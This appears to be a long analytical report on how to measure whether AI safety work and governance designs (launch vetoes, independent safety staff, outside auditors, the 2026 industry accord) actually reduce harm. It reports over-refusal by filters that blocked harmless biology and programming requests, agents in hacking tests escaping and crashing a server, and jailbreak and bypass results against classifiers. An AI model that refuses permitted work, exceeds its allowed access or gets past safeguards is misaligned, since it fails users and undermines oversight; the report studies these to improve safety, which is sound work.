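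The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled, and increased compute use by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The researchers then compared the protected model with an unprotected one on 5,681 attacks of kinds they had kept out of the training data. 86% of the attacks succeeded without the classifiers, and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. This comparison combines a removal test with fresh cases, although the company's own researchers generated the attacks.

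They also compared combinations of safeguards on a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, adding the classifier on users' messages reduced it to 2%, and adding the classifier on answers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers prevented far more harmful answers than the training did, but this could be different for ordinary misuse, because the attackers had designed their prompts to get past the whole system.

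*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares the earlier design with three newer ones. The production version screens every conversation with a low-compute check of the model's internal activity, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute.

| Version | Computing cost, with the earlier design at 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
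|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The drop in computing overhead is large and well established. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% for the production version.

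The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the production version. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the test questions and rewards partway through the series.

The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is only about 32% when measured against the rebuilt earlier design, which refused 0.073% of requests. The two intermediate versions refused less often than the production version. The 0.05% probably includes some correct refusals, so the share of harmless requests refused may be lower still.

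The production version passes the tracing test, because Cunningham and colleagues state that it guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released product. There is less evidence of decisions made in advance. The 2025 researchers set limits on false alarms when they tuned their classifiers, which is different from setting a result that would stop a launch. Neither paper measures how much real misuse the classifiers prevented. The classifiers are still a much better example of effective safety work than a high benchmark score, since several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion and the product changed.

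### Measurements by outsiders

Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, so measurements from elsewhere are valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. They eventually succeeded against every system they tested.

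The institute also found uneven coverage. A model that resisted attacks in biology might be much weaker in other areas, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any attack. Coverage was also a problem for half of the fraud filter's traffic.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. This is some of the best evidence that safety teams can make a difference, because a company can't expect strong safeguards just from training a more capable model.

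For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The attacks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded for less than $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every subject tested.

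Companies had usually compared each new model with their own previous one, which cannot show a buyer whether a competitor's product is safer. FAR.AI describes its result as a floor, since it held some attacks back and a skilled attacker would do better. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the result was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His point is fair, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competitors' models. FAR.AI also had an earlier connection to the companies, as it had tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

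Outsiders can test a safeguard properly only if they can tell when it is active. Anthropic at first planned for Fable 5 to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be building competing models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics objected that this would stop academics from measuring the model reliably. Anthropic dropped the secrecy the day after the launch and now tells users when it switches them to a weaker model.

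### An outside finding against Fable 5

Outsiders also contradicted Anthropic's judgement about Fable 5. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". An outside bug bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. The order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The model returned on 1 July.

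The government evidently disagreed that the safeguards were ready. The bug bounty result could still have been correct, since a method that gets past a safeguard in some cases isn't necessarily universal. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale, which would make such disagreements easier to settle.

The finding is easy to trace to a change in the deployed system. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests in question, and the model returned less than three weeks after the order. However, the filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

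Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A reporter for Understanding AI found that asking "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a rewritten filter had reduced such switches by about 85%, an improvement for patients and students. But it gives no figure for how many harmful requests the new filter misses. Judging the safeguard requires both numbers, because turning the filter off would also have eliminated the switches.

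### Safety clutter on building sites

Launch reviews, forms and meetings are harder to test than filters. Safety scientists have studied a similar problem in industry. In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. Clutter grows when firms duplicate a task, apply a rule where the danger does not exist, or specify a simple precaution in too much detail. Firms also find it easier to add a task after an accident than to remove one later.

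In *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from Australian construction firms, their clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. One described a company that could track its vehicles in real time but still made drivers fill in a journey form. Another said that firms had added a short risk card on top of the very long safety documents for each job because nobody read those documents. Clients' auditors made the problem worse by asking for different things.

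In 2026, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, set out a way to find it. They held three day-long discussions with 29 experienced construction professionals, and asked four things about each safety activity:

- What do people actually do?
- What is it for?
- How do they carry it out, and what does it demand of them?
- What, if anything, makes it clutter?

A researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites, following crews through whole shifts. Workers had found it hard to discuss clutter in the abstract, so the researcher asked about whatever task they were doing. The team identified 11 types of clutter and found that a useful activity can contain a wasteful part. The table gives four of these types, with invented equivalents from an AI company.

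| Type of clutter | On a building site | In an AI launch review |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | Three meetings before a job starts | Three teams ask for the same test results on different forms |
| Overdone | Four departments sign a permit that only one of them understands | Four vice-presidents approve a safety report that one of them has read |
| Dead-end | Workers file more near-miss reports than anyone can read | Staff update a list of risks that nobody opens |
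| Obsolete | A general policy no longer matches the work | A test uses questions that every model has passed for two years |

A company can fix the first three by merging the forms, cutting the signatures and giving the list to someone who will act on it. Raheemy and colleagues would remove the obsolete test, because running it differently would not make it useful.

The study relied on practitioners' judgement and did not measure injuries. Workers may dislike a form that protects them, and a firm may call a rule clutter because it is expensive. Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when firms remove supposed clutter, so a company that cuts much of its review at once is taking a risk.

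### Removing steps from a launch review

An AI company can ask what would happen at the next launch if it removed a particular step from its safety review. Staff could begin by listing every step, the hours it takes, who reads the result, and what changed because of it in the last ten launches. A step that changed nothing deserves a closer look, but it may still be useful. If a step catches a serious fault in one launch out of 50, it has an 82% chance of catching nothing in ten launches.

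A safer trial is to keep the step but, for minor updates, withhold its result from managers until they have made a provisional decision. They would then read the result before the launch and record whether it changed their minds. If it never does, the step is probably not influencing decisions, whatever its quality.

Planting faults in a model can show whether a safety review works. Engineers could put ten known faults into private copies of the model and mix those copies with normal ones. A review that finds eight of the ten, with few false alarms, is worth keeping even if it has found nothing in a real launch for a year. A review that finds none should be fixed or dropped. The planted faults have to resemble those found in real models, or reviewers will learn to recognise the planted ones.

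Neither trial would detect deterrence, since product teams may fix faults early because they know a review is coming. Some of the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had seen this happen. Before removing a step permanently, a company could drop it for a randomly chosen half of its low-risk updates and check later whether those updates had more faults than the rest.

### Rare disasters and reassuring results

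Incident records are of little use for judging safeguards against the worst risks. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises only from about 90% to 95%, so a quiet decade would be very weak evidence that the safeguard worked. The company has to rely instead on removal tests, fresh attacks and near misses, such as a dangerous request that one safeguard stopped after two others had let it through.

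Estimating the risk of a disaster from those results requires assumptions. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker needs help with many steps. If an attacker needed ten detailed answers and had a 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present this model as an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. An attacker who fails may also try again, or switch to one of the weaker AI models that FAR.AI tested.

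Some preventive work leaves no safeguard that can be removed to test its effect. If a researcher persuades a designer to drop a risky feature during planning, there is no filter to switch off and no incident to count. The best evidence is probably a dated plan from before the conversation, a revised plan from after it, and the designer's own account of why the plan changed.

A safety test can also be valuable when its result doesn't change the decision to launch. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and a test catches 90% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. The test will stop only 9% of launches. In the other 91%, managers will go ahead as planned, but the chance that the model has a serious fault will have fallen from 10% to about 1%. Someone who looks at a single launch will therefore usually see no effect. The test's value depends on whether managers would have stopped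 the launch if it had found a fault, and the best evidence of that is their written commitments and their response to earlier bad results.

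## Organisational designs that tie safety work to results

A manager's written promise to stop a launch does little if nobody can enforce it. Companies and governments have tried to give safety findings more influence in four ways. They let someone outside the product team delay a release, reward staff for outcomes, make safety staff independent of product managers, or bring in outsiders to check the work. Banks, chemical makers and NASA have used similar designs, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

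### Authority to delay a release

Suppose a safety officer in the warfarin example could block the launch until the rate of dangerous answers fell below 2%. The managers would have to fix the chatbot or persuade the officer that the limit was wrong. This power would make a finding harder to ignore, though it wouldn't help with a fault that nobody has found.

Some responsible-AI teams had the power to delay releases through compulsory reviews. In 2024 OpenAI gave similar power to its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release until the company has dealt with any safety concerns.

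In October 2025 that authority became part of a legal agreement. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a non-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to object. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee these powers and protections:

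- It belongs to the non-profit, and it oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can require mitigations, up to halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the corporation, but can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

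On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same conditions.

As written, these powers are strong. The right to stop a model that has met every threshold is especially useful, because thresholds cover only the risks people thought to measure. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, did well on OpenAI's usual tests.

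The committee has used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Outsiders don't know which models he meant or what changed during the delays, so they can't tell whether the delays protected anyone. The time could have gone to fixing a serious fault or only to finishing a report.

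The attack on Hugging Face suggests how such a power can have little practical effect. The committee's remit covers development, so it could have objected to how OpenAI was testing its models. But the coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later. Part-time board members can't block tests they don't know about, and the coalition found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

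Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to halt development and deployment if tests showed that a model could cross certain risk thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, weakened that commitment. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company will no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one. Anthropic cited the pace of progress and the lack of federal regulation.

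A reasonable argument for the change is that the public gains little if one careful company stops and its competitors carry on. But the exception applies when competition is strongest, which is also when safety staff most need a rule to point to. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that it broke promises that other people had relied on.

The new policy relies more on disclosure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy's main parts as a roadmap of safety goals, a risk report every three to six months, and points at which senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances in capabilities. The trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. thezvi concludes that the policy depends on trust in Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time.

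Anthropic has since strengthened outside review. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has separate provisions on selecting reviewers and on their access. A reviewer can warn the public that a decision was dangerous, but unlike the old promise to stop, a review leaves the decision with the company.

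### Rewards based on outcomes

A veto comes after staff have chosen what to work on. Rewards can influence that choice, especially if a company rewards its safety team for reducing harm among real users rather than for the number of safeguards it ships. Some safety and product teams share targets, which gives product managers the same incentive.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a good example of such a goal. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, nearly three months early.

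Anthropic named a demanding comparison for its jailbreak goal before it did the work, so the team could clearly have failed. Another goal was to launch a set of ambitious research projects. Anthropic recorded that goal as achieved once the projects had started, then replaced it with more detailed ones. Anthropic also judged its own success, and even meeting the jailbreak goal does not by itself make a product safer, because finding a jailbreak helps users only after someone fixes it.

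Rewards for outcomes work badly when the outcome is rare. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in a year is 2% if a team does nothing and 1% if it does excellent work. A $50,000 bonus for a year without incidents is then worth $49,000 on average to the idle team and $49,500 to the excellent one, a difference of only $500. A team that has an incident can gain the full $50,000 by hiding it. OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, has warned that bonuses for injury-free periods can discourage workers from reporting injuries. For rare harms, a company would probably do better to reward staff who find and report near misses.

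Evidence from workplace diversity programmes suggests that judging managers by results may not be enough. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied these programmes at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They used workforce figures that employers had filed with the government and a survey of when each workplace had adopted each programme. They examined how the odds that managers were white women, black women or black men changed.

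After a workplace made a committee or full-time staff responsible for diversity, those odds rose by roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the group. Diversity training had little effect overall and was followed by a slight fall in the odds for black women. Including diversity in managers' performance reviews also did little by itself. Training and reviews worked better where someone was responsible for the results.

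Kalev and colleagues compared workplaces with themselves over time, which rules out lasting differences between employers as an explanation, but not changes such as the arrival of a chief executive who both appointed a committee and promoted more women. Women in management are also much easier to count than prevented harms. Still, the study gives an AI company some reason to appoint a person who must follow up on dangerous medical answers before it pays for another course on responsible AI.

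### Independence from product managers

The person responsible for following up also needs protection from the people whose launch they might delay. NASA learned this after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the possible damage, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme funded the NASA safety staff who were supposed to check it. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical standards and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. The authority would also decide which events counted as abnormal and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. At an AI company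 with such an authority, a manager with a launch date to meet could not grant an exception for a model that had failed a test.

The board's argument is persuasive, but it rests on a detailed study of one organisation, without a comparison. NASA changed its technical oversight afterwards, and the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. But even at the earlier rate of two crews lost in 113 flights, 22 flights would pass without a loss about two times in three.

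Banks provide better statistical evidence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the risk functions of more than 70 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. The score also reflected the board risk committee's experience and how often it met.

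One study scored banks on how much standing their risk officer had, so a bank that merely created the job would have scored badly. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

Cautious banks may choose both a powerful risk officer and safer loans, which would make the officer partly a sign of caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, but a change in a bank's attitude to risk could still affect both the officer's power and the loans. Another difference from AI is that the study looked at losses that hurt the banks and their shareholders, whereas a chatbot's dangerous medical advice mostly hurts other people. A powerful safety officer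 who protects only the company might pay little attention to that harm.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies similar ideas to the developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a commitment could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which complained that it lacked chips.

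The code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include:

- incentives and enough independence for staff to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments
- open challenge to decisions about risk
- anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns
- no retaliation against employees who report risks to the authorities

These are examples, so a company can choose among them. It could run the survey every year, report that 90% of staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and still promote people mainly for launches. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But signing matters more than an ordinary pledge, because companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

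Independence has a cost, because staff who work outside product teams hear less about what those teams are doing. Suppose a safety researcher inside the chatbot team learns of 90% of its serious faults, but presses only half of them because the product manager writes her performance review. She presses 45% of all the faults. A reviewer in a separate department learns of only 40% but presses 95% of those, or 38% of the total. Neither arrangement is clearly better. If the company has both, and their successes are independent, at least one of them will press about 66% of the faults:

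1 − (0.55 × 0.62) ≈ 0.66

In 2025, OpenAI put governance of severe risks under its Safety Advisory Group and spread the practical work of testing and mitigation across several teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The group's leader serves for one year. A fixed term brings in new views and makes it harder for a leader to get too close to product managers. But the leader also soon needs another job, perhaps from an executive whose launches the group has reviewed.

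A separate safety department can become ineffective if product teams are free to ignore its objections. The Columbia board tried to prevent this by proposing an authority with sole control over the exceptions managers would need before they could launch.

### Outside verification

Even independent staff work for the company. Outside verification brings in people who can check the company's claims and, ideally, publish what they find. It helps most with misleading measures and broken promises.

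In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later required its members to join Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme with codes on health, safety and the environment. The early programme had no independent inspections and no real penalties for members who ignored the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other firms, using public records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 American plants and adjusting for each plant's size and branch of the industry. They found no evidence that membership led firms to improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. They argued that, without sanctions, firms could join for the reputation and change little.

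The firms that joined the programme differed from those that did not, so the comparison can't fully isolate the programme's effect. It would also miss any improvement the programme caused across the whole industry. The study measured emissions rather than accidents like the one at Bhopal. Even so, the firms that joined had signed up to detailed codes, and their emissions did not fall faster than those of other firms.

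Having auditors is not enough either, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their readings.

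Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, this is much stronger evidence of causation than the studies of banks, diversity programmes and chemical firms. The plants faced a state regulator that could punish them, so honest audits might achieve less where nobody has that power.

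AI companies still use a system closer to Gujarat's old one. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Both companies had also sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic eventually agreed to fairly generous terms with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was redacted.

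This arrangement avoids much of the trade-off between access and independence, since the evaluators work inside the company but no product manager writes their performance reviews. But there may be too few of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier company. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could still investigate a few important decisions well if they get to choose which ones.

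Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing part of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it, which makes Accenture an awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator in that position can do honest work, but a harsh report could damage a valuable business relationship.

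OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the projects:

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, before it can publish what employees say |
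| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's work could show whether OpenAI's tests have gaps that make good scores misleading, and it hopes to learn in 2027 how test results inform release decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would match Anthropic's employee-level access, but thezvi argues that it has not done so. The projects are short, and the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

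### Six teams and six auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes all the parts of such a system. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

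The accord gave no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed on some. All five could produce visible output without making a single system safer:

| Commitment | Deadline | An easy way to meet it | Evidence that it made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December | Give existing staff a new title | The team finds faults, and managers fix them |
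| Hire an external auditor | 31 December | Sign a contract with a business partner | The auditor tests live systems on fresh cases and publishes the results |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December | List projects already under way | Each project names the harm it should reduce and by how much |
| Have minimum standards for the controls | 31 January | Write down current practice | A model fails, and the company holds it back |
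| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January | Listen to a presentation | The committee follows each serious fault until someone has tested the fix |

The auditors have no binding deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who test different things, and nobody could compare the results.

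The accord says companies should make sure "any issues are remediated", which suggests measuring the faults found and fixed rather than the number of teams. Suppose an auditor finds 20 serious faults, the company says it has fixed 15, and a second test confirms 12 of the fixes. Each of these figures is useful. A company that reports fixing all three of its faults may just have hired a less thorough auditor. The government could guard against this by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and by choosing the auditors itself.

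Like Responsible Care, the accord lacks penalties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord is stronger than Responsible Care in that it requires outside auditors from the start. It also has only six signatories, all prominent, so reporters and rivals can easily notice if one drops out, though it will be harder for them to notice if a company keeps its safety team and auditor but ignores both.

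### Amodei's proposal and regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to replace voluntary promises with law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed the accord but argued that even one company abandoning its commitments could put the public at risk.

*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) summarises the five parts of his 30 November proposal. Companies would have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and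 it would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

A law could fix the main weakness of the current arrangements for evaluators, which is that each company decides whom to admit and what they may see. Companies may also want a common rule because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, so it will probably wait for less time than it thinks is safe. Anthropic, for example, plans to try a waiting period of 14 days, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei would impose on everyone.

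Anthropic's delay to pre-training will last at least six weeks, according to InfoCom. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to join them. These numbers measure effort, but whether the next model behaves better will depend on what those people do and whether managers act on their work.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the proposal as "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Leading companies can do this by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that an expert had a similar suspicion about OpenAI, which had asked California to strengthen an AI safety law it had lobbied against a year earlier.

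The cost of complying is a legitimate concern, especially for smaller companies. If hosting evaluators and preparing risk reports cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $100 billion, but 10% for one earning $500 million. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models and helping to pay for evaluators through a central fund.

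Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. The waiting period would slow the companies furthest ahead at using AI to build better AI, including Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, also quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would normally want the opposite on both points.

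Companies could still capture the evaluation process later and less visibly. The most experienced evaluators will be those that Anthropic and OpenAI chose, and they will have developed their methods under conditions those companies set. If the government licenses these evaluators and adopts their methods, companies will have helped design their own inspections. To prevent this, lawmakers could bar evaluators from doing other business with the companies they assess, as a group of evaluators has urged in an open letter.

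Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports much of the plan but doesn't see how a law could define a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He also doubts that audits will matter unless bad results have consequences. The power to block a model would create a consequence, if officials were willing to use it against a popular product.

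### The people who hold the roles

Some of these teams and committees will probably be ceremonial at first, but they may not stay that way. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), the sociologist András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting method largely for show. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people with the right training, who believed in the method. As they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use it for real decisions. This is only one agency, but it shows how a symbolic role can gain power once capable people take it seriously.

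OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may test the same idea. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He helped start research on RLHF, has since worked on testing frontier models for the US government, and takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. He will attend the corporation's board meetings without a vote, which also helps meet the requirement for more directors who serve only the non-profit.

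Christiano is much better placed than most directors to notice a weak test or ask for a missing result, but he still needs time, staff and information. A capable person can also make an ineffective committee look better than it is, so his appointment is good news only if he can influence decisions or is willing to resign publicly when he can't. The committee's record over the next few launches will be better evidence of its effectiveness than his reputation.

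Committees and evaluators both depend on employees willing to tell them what is going wrong. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who dispute the company's claim that they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied firing the three for raising safety concerns.

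Outsiders can't tell who is right, since the company has not published details. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. The remaining staff don't know exactly what the three are accused of doing, and employees who aren't sure which conversations with evaluators are safe will probably have fewer of them. The researchers sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The committee's response will help show how independent it is.

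Internal channels for reporting safety concerns help, but the reports usually go to someone at the company. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy. California's SB 53 goes further by protecting certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support whistleblower protection at AI companies and mandatory incident reporting.

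Job applicants can apply pressure too. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have told them. This rewards companies for practices that applicants can see, so it probably works well for published risk reports and outside evaluators, but less well for a filter that catches brand names.

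SB 53 shows that outside pressure can also weaken the promises it is meant to enforce. The law requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. In February, Fortune reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken its plan when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, noted that the law requires little, since companies write the plans themselves and may change them.

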